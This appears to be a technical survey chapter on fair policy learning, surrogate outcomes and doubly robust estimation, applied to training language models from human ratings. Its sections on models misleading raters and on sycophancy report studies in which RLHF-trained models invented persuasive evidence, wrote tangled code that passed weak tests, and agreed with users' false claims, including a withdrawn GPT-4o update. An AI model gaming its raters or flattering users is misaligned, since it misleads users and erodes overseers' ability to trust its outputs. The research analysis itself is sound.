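Comparing named groups also risks making them equal by making people worse off. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) propose a procedure that avoids this. The planner first discards any policy if another allowed policy would make one group better off without making the other worse off. The policies that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, and the planner picks the least unfair of them.

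Suppose a training programme has places for half of a population with equally many women and men. Training raises a woman's outcome by 2 and a man's by 4, and unfairness is the difference between the groups' average gains. Closing the programme is perfectly fair, since nobody gains, but it is not on the frontier, where policies fill every place. Giving all the places to men produces average gains of 4 for men and 0 for women. Training two thirds of the women and one third of the men removes the unfairness by giving both groups an average gain of 1.33, but it lowers the overall average gain from 2 to 1.33.

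To trace the frontier, the planner chooses a weight w between 0 and 1, maximizes

w · (women's welfare) + (1 − w) · (men's welfare)

and repeats this for other weights. Viviano and Bradic use about √n evenly spaced weights and estimate each group's welfare with doubly robust scores. They keep every policy that comes within a small tolerance of the maximum for at least one weight, then search these for the least unfair. With overlap, bounded outcomes and no unmeasured confounding, the excess unfairness shrinks at the rate √(v/n) for measures such as the gap in average gains or in the share treated.

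Weighted sums can miss part of the frontier if policies must be deterministic. Suppose three policies give women and men gains of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). The last is on the frontier and is the fairest, but with any weights that sum to one it scores 1.5, while one of the others scores at least 2. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines its objectives differently for this reason.

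Viviano and Bradic applied their method to 335 finalists for an undergraduate entrepreneurship programme in North America. Of these, 26% were women and 53% attended. The outcome was whether a person worked in the start-up after the programme. Attendance wasn't random, so the estimates rely on adjusting for recorded characteristics. The admission rules were linear and could admit at most 150 people.

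| Rule | Women working in the start-up | Men working in the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize welfare, may use gender | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Maximize welfare, may not use gender | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| May not use gender, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Frontier policy with the smallest gap in admission rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

Under the rule that requires women to gain at least as much as men, both groups do worse than under the unrestricted rule. Viviano and Bradic use this as evidence that fairness constraints can hurt everyone. But the rule also bans using gender, and that ban alone lowers women's result by almost 9 points. The fairness requirement then raises women's result by about 4 points and lowers men's by 2. If the law forbids using gender, the unrestricted rule isn't available, and the requirement is a trade-off between the groups. With a different set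 of characteristics (the interviewer's score and the school's rank), the requirement changed neither group's result. The data included only about 87 women, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

The frontier policy is much better for women and worse for men than the unrestricted rule, and it lowers the overall rate from about 30% to 27%. Viviano and Bradic present it as an advantage that the planner need not choose a weight for each group. The measure of unfairness determines the weights instead. Minimizing the gap in admission rates amounts to a weight of 0.92 on women's welfare, whereas a measure based on envy between the groups gave the same results as the unrestricted rule.

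### Equal treatment and equal results

Bian and colleagues distinguish two goals that a single measure of unfairness can fail to separate. *Action fairness* requires that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. *Outcome fairness* requires that these people do equally well on average across groups. A training programme may admit women and men equally but still lead to unequal results if they have unequal access to transport or childcare.

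Both goals are compatible only in some cases. Suppose everyone with characteristics x gets the treatment with probability p. Let g₁ be women's average outcome minus men's with the treatment, and g₀ the same difference without it. The gap in results is

p · g₁ + (1 − p) · g₀

This can be zero for some p only if g₁ and g₀ have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. For example, women may average 6 with training and 5 without, while men average 8 with training and 4 without. The gap between women and men is then −2 with training and +1 without, so training a random third of each group gives both an average of 5.33. Training everyone would give women 6 and men 8. The doubly fair policy therefore leaves both groups worse off than training everyone would, and Viviano and Bradic's procedure would not allow it.

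When the goals conflict, Bian and colleagues look for policies where neither kind of unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other. Among these, they prefer policies with a high value to the decision-maker, which may differ from the outcome used to judge fairness. In their application to Belgian motor insurance, they measure value by the company's revenue and judge fairness by the customer's welfare. They report less unfairness of both kinds, with a modest loss of revenue.

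For a chatbot, action fairness would mean that a prompt gets the same distribution of responses no matter who asks. Outcome fairness would mean that the responses are equally useful to different users, which may require a longer explanation for a beginner than for an expert.

### Training for the group that does worst

Much of the alignment research on group fairness focuses on the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first sorts raters into clusters by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, then refitting each model on its own raters. It then uses reinforcement learning to update the language model in favour of whichever cluster currently has the lowest average reward.

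In their larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equally large, 48.8% when the other group was twice as large, and 42.0% when it was ten times as large. They then trained Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the model trained with the max-min method won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. The model trained with a single reward model fitted to the ten-to-one mix won 55.1% and 45.1%, respectively.

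The max-min run, however, had equal numbers of both kinds of rater, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model that also had equal numbers, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With one independent verdict for each of 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the remaining advantage is only suggestive.

Finding the cluster with the lowest reward also requires reward levels that are comparable across clusters, and comparisons between responses don't determine those levels. In the earlier case, where the majority prefers A by 1 and the minority prefers B by 3, we can set each group's less preferred response to zero.

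| Constant added to rewards | Lowest group reward with A | Lowest group reward with B | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 2 for the minority | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 for the majority | 0 | 2 | B |

All three versions fit the comparisons equally well. Such constants raise every policy's average by the same amount, so they can't change which policy has the highest average. Maximizing an average therefore requires only a common unit, but max-min training also requires a common zero. So do rank-weighted welfare and the worst-off average, because they depend on who is badly off. Inequality-averse criteria therefore carry over to ratings only if we can assume a common zero, and pairwise choices alone can't justify that assumption.

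A developer could set each group's zero at its utility under the reference policy. If that policy gives A and B equally often, any change on this prompt hurts one group, so max-min training leaves the response probabilities unchanged. This choice of zero also treats all groups as equally well off at the start, including any that the reference policy serves badly.

Economists sometimes have better data for this purpose. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) shows how choice probabilities can reveal the distribution of a suitably normalized utility, to which a planner can apply distributional weights. Its example is the demand for private tuition in India, where choices respond to prices and incomes, whereas raters pay nothing for the response they choose.

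### Fitting each group's choices

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the highest DPO loss of any group instead of comparing reward levels. During training, the algorithm raises the weight of groups whose losses have been high, so that those groups' comparisons have more influence on the next update.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of their method with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated the most popular answer in each country as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. With the Gemma-2B model, the method improved accuracy for the worst-performing country and made the losses more even across countries. They say that it offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. They also add the group's name to the prompt, so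 a flexible enough model can answer each group separately without having to resolve conflicts between them.

A high loss shows that a group's choices are hard to predict, not that the group is badly served. Suppose that 90% of one group prefer the same response, while another group splits 55 to 45. Before training, the DPO loss is 0.693 for both. The lowest achievable loss is 0.325 for the first group and 0.688 for the second. Minimizing the highest loss therefore doesn't require reducing the first group's loss below 0.688, although that group has much more to gain. In simulations with known rewards, however, Ramesh and colleagues found that the worst-off group lost less actual reward, so a group's DPO loss and how well it is served can improve together.

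Separate reward models remove the need for one model to fit everybody. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, 20 each preferring concise, detailed or technical answers. They collected 971 comparisons, clustered the raters and fitted one reward model per cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, with gains in every group, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

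Gopinadh and colleagues describe the problem as a majority dominating minorities, but their simulated groups were equally large, so the experiment mainly shows the loss from fitting one model to conflicting tastes. They did not train a language model on these rewards. A developer who did so would have to know each user's cluster, and would give up action fairness by answering the clusters differently.

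### The frontier with ratings

Viviano and Bradic's frontier requires less information from ratings than max-min training does. Suppose everyone in a group has the same reward function, since otherwise comparisons may not reveal the group's average reward. Suppose also that there are two equally common prompts, and that gains are measured relative to always giving response B.

| Policy | Majority's average gain | Minority's average gain |
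|---|---|---|
| A coin flip on both prompts | 1 | −1 |
| A on the first prompt, B on the second | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Here the majority prefers A by 3 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second, while the minority prefers B by 1 on the first and by 3 on the second. Choosing A on the first prompt and B on the second gives each group its preferred response where it cares more, which is better for both groups than flipping a coin on each prompt. This remains true if we multiply the minority's rewards by 10 or add a constant to them. Tracing the frontier requires comparing each group's gains across prompts, but not comparing one group's gains with the other's.

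A developer choosing the least unfair policy needs a common scale for the groups' welfare only if they define unfairness as a difference in welfare. They could instead compare how often each group gets its preferred response, which is half the time for both groups under the second policy. The rating data must record each rater's group, but the finished model does not need its users' groups as an input.

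The guarantee for exact searches of small policy classes doesn't apply to a language model. A developer could still train a few models with different group weights and compare them on new ratings from each group, but the best of these models may not be on the full frontier.

### Raters, users and people written about

In a training programme, the outcomes that count are those of the people who get a place. A chatbot can be unfair to the raters whose preferences it learns, to the users who ask it questions, or to the people its answers describe. Studies of reward models sometimes switch between these groups.

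Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add fairness constraints to the fitting of a reward model. One version requires the model to give the recorded choices of each demographic group nearly the same average probability. They trained it on PRISM, which records raters' demographics, and tested it on BBQ, a set of questions about people that can elicit stereotyped answers. On questions where the text doesn't contain the answer, the bias score of the Gemma-2-2B model fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. The bias scores of two other models fell from about 12 and 11 to about 9.

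These comparisons use the original language models as the baseline and don't include an unconstrained reward model trained on the same data, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the constraint. It is also not obvious why equal accuracy across groups of raters should reduce stereotypes about the people in the questions. When Choi and colleagues used the constrained reward models to pick the least toxic of ten responses, average toxicity fell by 54% to 81% for Gemma, but by less than 10% for the other two.

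Equal accuracy across groups can require worse predictions. In the example with 90% and 55% agreement, a reward model with the correct probabilities gives the recorded choices an average probability of 0.82 in the first group and 0.505 in the second. No model that sees only the prompt and responses can exceed 0.55 in the second group. Exact equality therefore requires lowering the first group's average to 0.55 or less, which discards much of the information in that group's ratings.

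Choi and colleagues also state a theorem that a reward model with this constraint leads to a policy at least as fair as one from an unconstrained reward model, up to a small error. This result deserves some caution because the constraint controls averages over recorded pairs, whereas the policy depends on the reward of every response it might generate.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, study fairness to users with different interests. They had eight reward models score 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight disciplines as answers to a request to write an abstract for a given title. They call a model fair if it gives each discipline the same average reward. Every model showed significant differences between disciplines, with at least 23 of the 28 pairs differing. The largest gap ranged from about 10% to 263% of the model's mean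 reward, depending on the model.

The reward gaps don't show that economists would get worse answers than physicists, because the abstracts respond to different prompts, and each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant that doesn't affect the exact RLHF solution. The percentages also depend on where zero is set. Average rewards of 1 and 2 differ by 67% of their mean, but adding 10 to both reduces this to 9%. The gaps would matter if a developer applied one reward threshold to all prompts, for example to filter training data. A more direct test would check how often the reward model picks the response that each discipline's users find more useful.

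### What PRISM makes possible

PRISM comes closer to the data that these methods need. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the rater. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they were users as well as raters. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that participants scored opening responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, and the participant scored two more responses at each turn.

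Because participants scored several responses to the same prompt, a developer can calculate each group's average score under any rule that picks among the recorded opening responses. By repeating this with different group weights, the developer can trace a frontier of the groups' average scores for such rules, but not for models that write new text.

The scores also have levels, so a developer could calculate the average for the worst-off tenth of users. But this assumes a score of 60 means the same to everyone. Subtracting each participant's mean would correct for people who rate more generously, but it would also remove the evidence that some people got worse answers throughout.

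Groups may also ask different questions. A low average score can reflect harder questions as well as worse service, so comparisons should account for the topic. PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, which is too few for reliable estimates in most of them. The census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States support better comparisons by age, gender and ethnicity, but not between small groups defined by combinations of these.

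PRISM's scores reflect what the person asking thought of an answer. If the answer insults someone else, the dataset contains no rating from that person. Measuring fairness to the people an answer describes would require separate judgements from members of those groups, or tests such as BBQ.

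## When the rating is not the benefit

Policy learning maximizes the recorded outcome, so if that outcome is a poor stand-in for what matters, the learned policy can do harm even when every estimate is accurate. Heart medicine provides a well-known example. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether such drugs also prevent deaths.

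According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomized only the 75% whose extra beats a drug suppressed, so by the usual measure the drugs worked for everyone in the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that over an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo. A policy learned from heart recordings would have given all these patients the drugs.

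### Surrogate outcomes

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that replaces an outcome which is slow or costly to observe. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for one: a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this standard into four conditions:

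- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment is unrelated to the true outcome.

The last condition is usually called *surrogacy*, and it did not hold for the CAST drugs. If extra beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, suppressing them would have lowered mortality. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls surrogacy "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A marker that meets it for one treatment may fail it for another.

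Economists try to make surrogacy more plausible by combining several short-term measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start with two datasets. A trial records treatments and short-term outcomes S, but ends too early to observe the long-term outcome Y. A second dataset records S and Y, but not the treatment. The second dataset gives the *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome:

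index(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people in the trial. Suppose an extra point in mathematics predicts $200 more in annual earnings and an extra point in reading predicts $100 more. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on annual earnings is $800.

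This requires no unmeasured confounding in the trial, surrogacy, and *comparability*. Comparability means that people with the same characteristics and short-term outcomes have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets. Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate the danger. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks without raising interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would wrongly predict more sales. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error.

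Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was 11.7 points over the first six quarters, but it later faded. They used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predict nine-year employment. With the index and only six quarters of Riverside data, they estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points.

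The two datasets alone could not have confirmed that the assumptions held. If surrogacy fails, the true effect differs from the estimate by

E[ Δ(S, X) · ρ(S, X) · (1 − ρ(S, X)) / ( e(X) · (1 − e(X)) ) ]

Here Δ is the difference in long-term outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same S and X, ρ is the share treated among people with that S and X, and e is the propensity. If the treatment doesn't affect the surrogates, ρ equals e and the error is the average of Δ. If we don't assume surrogacy, the Riverside data are consistent with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

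Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause of both the short- and long-term outcomes is enough to make it fail. For example, people who already like a service use it more and stay longer, so past data exaggerate how much extra use increases retention. A change can then raise use while lowering retention, which is called the *surrogate paradox*.

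The index can still be a good target for policy learning. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used it to predict 18-month revenue, learned whom to target from those predictions, and later checked them against actual revenue. Once the index included more than a month of data, the effects estimated with it were indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

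### Certifying a reward that may be too high

Sometimes nobody can predict the true outcome, but experts can put an upper bound on how much the recorded outcome overstates it. In *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, Ishikawa and Tamano propose a method called PROWL for this case. Its inputs are patient characteristics, treatments with known propensities, recorded rewards R between 0 and 1, and a *certificate* U, which guarantees that the true reward R* is at least R − U. PROWL replaces each recorded reward with a certified reward, the larger of R − U and zero, and then applies outcome-weighted learning.

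Suppose the average recorded reward is 0.8 with the drug and 0.7 without it, but the first may be up to 0.3 too high and the second up to 0.1 too high. The certified rewards are then 0.5 and 0.6, so PROWL withholds the drug. If both rewards could be 0.2 too high, the certified rewards would be 0.6 and 0.5, and PROWL would give the drug. The certificate affects the choice only when the possible overstatement differs between treatments, or when rewards are so low that the limit at zero applies.

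Like the PAC-Bayes method of Kitagawa and colleagues, PROWL draws its policy from a learned distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true welfare satisfies

V*(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − K · [ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + log(1/δ) ) / (ηn) + η/8 ], with K = 2/ε − 1

V̂ is the welfare estimated from certified rewards, P is the prior over policies, ε is a lower limit on the propensities, and η is a learning rate fixed in advance. For an evenly split trial with n = 1,000, a divergence of 5, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.25, the guarantee is 0.19 below the estimate. PROWL picks the Q that maximizes the right-hand side.

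This approach maximizes a guaranteed minimum, so it has the same weakness as the planner who maximizes the lowest possible welfare and never adopts a new treatment. In the example, the drug may be better. If the certificate is loose, every option looks poor and there is little basis for choosing.

In simulations with 200 patients, PROWL did about as well as the best standard methods when both treatments' rewards were equally overstated. When one treatment's reward was overstated for vulnerable patients, the standard methods' regret rose with the overstatement, while PROWL's stayed low. The simulations gave PROWL the correct certificate, which is the hardest input to obtain in practice.

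Ishikawa and Tamano also used a trial that randomized whether doctors received electronic alerts about patients with acute kidney injury. The reward weighted surviving 14 days at 0.60, avoiding dialysis at 0.25 and avoiding progression of the injury at 0.15. Since these weights are debatable, the certified reward used the least favourable weights within a small range. The estimated certified welfare was 0.905 for never sending alerts, 0.900 for always sending them and 0.904 for PROWL. PROWL without a certificate also scored 0.904, so this trial gives little evidence that certification helps.

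### When a model learns to convince its raters

For ratings, surrogacy would require that two responses to the same prompt with the same rating benefit the user equally. Comparability would require that a given rating indicate the same benefit whether the response came from the model before or after training. Training undermines both because it searches an enormous range of texts for whatever raises the rating, including changes that only make a response more convincing. This problem differs from a reward model's errors on responses unlike its training data, because here the raters themselves are wrong.

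In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this using tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

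The researchers used PPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
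|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not less careful. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, correctness rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. The models are small by current standards and the raters had little time, so the exact rates may not apply to today's systems.

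A surrogate index would not have revealed the problem. Suppose half of all programs are correct before and after training, raters always approve 80% of the correct ones, and approval of wrong programs rises from 30% to 48%, as in the experiment. Before training, 73% of approved programs and 22% of rejected ones are correct. Training raises overall approval from 55% to 64%, so an index fitted to the old programs predicts a gain in correctness of about 4.5 percentage points, when the true gain is zero. Whether ratings can guide training therefore depends on comparability between the old model's responses and the new one's.

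### Sycophancy

A model can also raise its ratings by agreeing with users who are wrong, a behaviour called *sycophancy*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes it more common. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false claim and 0 otherwise. Under the exact RLHF solution π*,

E[g] under π* − E[g] under ref = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

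where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average of exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then 0.20. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 34%, and β = 0.1 raises it to 76%. If raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time, β = 0.1 would lower agreement to 5%.

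Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each of many prompts containing a mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

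Human preference data contain a weaker and less uniform tendency. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with users and whether the users' claims deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of test cases. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more strongly with the user than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less strongly.

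| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is appropriate because the user is often right. But Chatbot Arena's users also strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. This complicates the earlier argument that ratings are closest to trial data when users judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophancy, since a user with a false belief tends to prefer the answer that agrees with it. The figures in the table fit that conjecture only loosely, and the datasets also differ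 in their prompts and responses.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

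Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small randomized test liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. The user test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it could not show whether training had raised users' approval without helping them more. CAST revealed the drugs' harm because it measured deaths rather than taking more heart recordings.

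### Remedies and what they cost

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.20 returns agreement to 30%. They prove that the smallest penalty that does this changes the trained policy as little as possible. A developer would need to detect both the false claim and the agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

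Replacing human raters with an AI judge can reintroduce the same problem through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. Training a small Llama model with instructions that emphasized these values produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than using instructions that played them down. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

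PROWL's certificates are hard to obtain for ratings. If a rating of 1 means approval and a benefit of 1 means a correct answer, a single approved wrong answer means U must be 1 for responses of that kind, so their certified reward is zero. A limit on the average overstatement would be enough to bound welfare, but training changes that average. In the invented programming example, approval exceeds correctness by 5 points before training and by 14 afterwards, so a 5-point limit measured before training would not hold for the new model.

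The closest counterpart to a trial that counts deaths is to have experts check a random sample of the new model's responses. A developer can then correct the cheap ratings:

average benefit = average rating + average of (expert verdict − rating) in the checked sample

This requires experts who can recognize the benefit, but not surrogacy or comparability. With 1,000 expert verdicts and a very large number of ratings, the standard error is at most 1 percentage point if raters err on 10% of responses. If they err on 45.7%, as they did on the trained model's programs, it can reach 2.1 points. With expert verdicts alone, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so it may be better to ignore ratings this unreliable.

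Wen and colleagues paid their students up to $9 per program. At that rate, a million verdicts would cost up to $9 million. These students still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Experts without time limits would cost more, and Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for large-scale training. Checking a finished model takes far fewer verdicts, but the developer has to repeat the check after each round of training.

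Measuring long-term outcomes takes time as well as money. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Satisfaction is still a surrogate for benefit, since people can remain pleased with bad advice. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which studies how technology firms run experiments, defines a short-run effect as one measured after 7 days or the length of a typical experiment. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a six-month outcome for one version would arrive after roughly two more updates. It would help with the current version only if early signs still predicted later benefit in the same way.

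## Correcting for how the ratings were collected

Even accurate ratings can mislead if the process that collected them favoured certain combinations of cases, actions and raters. Hospital records have this problem when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients.

An analyst can correct for this by modelling the outcome and comparing predictions for similar patients, or by weighting each patient by the inverse of the propensity. The first method fails if the outcome model is wrong, and the second if the propensities are wrong. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods and needs only the outcome model or the propensities to be right.

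### A prediction plus a correction

Let m(x, a) be the average outcome under treatment a for patients with characteristics x, and let a hat mark an estimate. A patient's doubly robust score for treatment a is

m̂(X, a) + 1{A = a} · ( Y − m̂(X, a) ) / ê(a | X)

The first part of the score is a prediction, available for every patient. The second part is the prediction's error for patients who got treatment a, scaled up to represent those who did not. To estimate V(d), the analyst takes each patient's score for the treatment d would choose and averages these scores across patients.

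In the six-patient trial, weighting alone gave an estimate of 6 for treating everyone, the average of the patients' contributions of 9, 12, 0, 15, 0 and 0. Suppose an outcome model predicts 6 for anyone on the drug. Patient 4 had a propensity of 1/3 and an outcome of 5, so this patient's score is 6 + 3 · (5 − 6) = 3. The six scores are 6, 9, 6, 3, 6 and 6. Their average is still 6, but they vary much less than the original contributions, so the correction is useful even in a trial with known propensities.

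Now suppose that patients with the same x get treatment a with true probability e. The correction averages (e/ê) · (m − m̂), so the average score misses the true m by

( e/ê − 1 ) · ( m − m̂ )

The first factor is zero if the propensity is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. For example, suppose the true average is 7 and the true propensity is 2/3. The wrong outcome model predicts 5, and the wrong propensity is 1/2.

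| Outcome model | Propensity | Model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 9.33 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 9.33 | 7.67 |

The product is also small when both models are slightly wrong. With 10,000 patients, two models whose errors shrink at the rate n^(−1/4) have errors of order 0.1, and their product is of order 0.01, about the same as the sampling noise in an average. But badly wrong propensities can make the estimate worse. If ê is a third of e, the first factor is 2, and the doubly robust estimate is twice as far from the truth as the outcome model alone.

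Neither model can correct for a factor, such as frailty, that affects both treatment and outcome but is missing from the records. The most important assumption for hospital records is therefore still that there is no unmeasured confounding.

### From scores to a policy

Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, use these scores to choose a policy. They estimate each person's gain from treatment as the score for treatment minus the score for no treatment, then pick the allowed policy with the largest total estimated gain among the people it treats. As in outcome-weighted learning, this amounts to weighted classification, where the label is the sign of the estimated gain and the weight is its size.

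They calculate the scores by *cross-fitting*. An analyst might split the data into five parts, fit the outcome and propensity models on four, and score the patients in the fifth, then repeat this for each part. Without this step, a flexible model could memorise a patient's own outcome, which would make the residual close to zero and remove almost all of the correction.

Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, the working-paper version, prove that for large enough samples

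average regret ≤ C · √( v · S / n )

apart from a logarithmic factor that usually equals 1. Here v is the VC dimension of the policy class and S is roughly the variance of one person's estimated gain when both models are right. The result requires overlap, no unmeasured confounding and an exact search of the class. The product of the two models' errors must also shrink faster than 1/√n. Athey and Wager extend the method to some cases with unmeasured confounding if an *instrument* is available. An instrument is something that shifts treatment but affects the outcome only through treatment, such as a lottery for places that some winners decline.

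Athey and Wager's bound depends on v and n in the same way as Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound for known propensities, so having to estimate the propensities no longer slows the rate. But Athey and Wager's bound holds only above some unspecified sample size, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's holds for every n.

Zhou, Athey and Wager extended the approach in 2023 to more than two treatments and found efficient algorithms for decision-tree policies, according to Bearth and colleagues. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies doubly robust scores to a worst-case version of welfare. The learned policy's regret also shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2) if the two models' errors shrink at rates whose exponents add up to at least 1/2.

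### Texts with measured outcomes

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The data are single texts, each with a number that records a reader's response. The weighting method, *causal preference optimization*, multiplies each response by the text's probability under the new model divided by its probability in the experiment. The doubly robust version replaces the response with the error in predicting it, then adds the average predicted response to texts that the new model would write.

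Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if either the outcome model or the probabilities of assigning each text are correct. They argue that the assignment probabilities are always correct for crowdsourced data, because the researchers assign texts to readers at random. If each reader gets one of n texts at random, every text has probability 1/n.

However, that distribution gives every text outside the collection a probability of zero, so overlap fails as soon as the new model writes something original. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities with a language model fine-tuned on the collection. This gives new texts a positive probability, but the probabilities are no longer known by design. Random assignment still ensures that readers' characteristics are unrelated to the texts they read.

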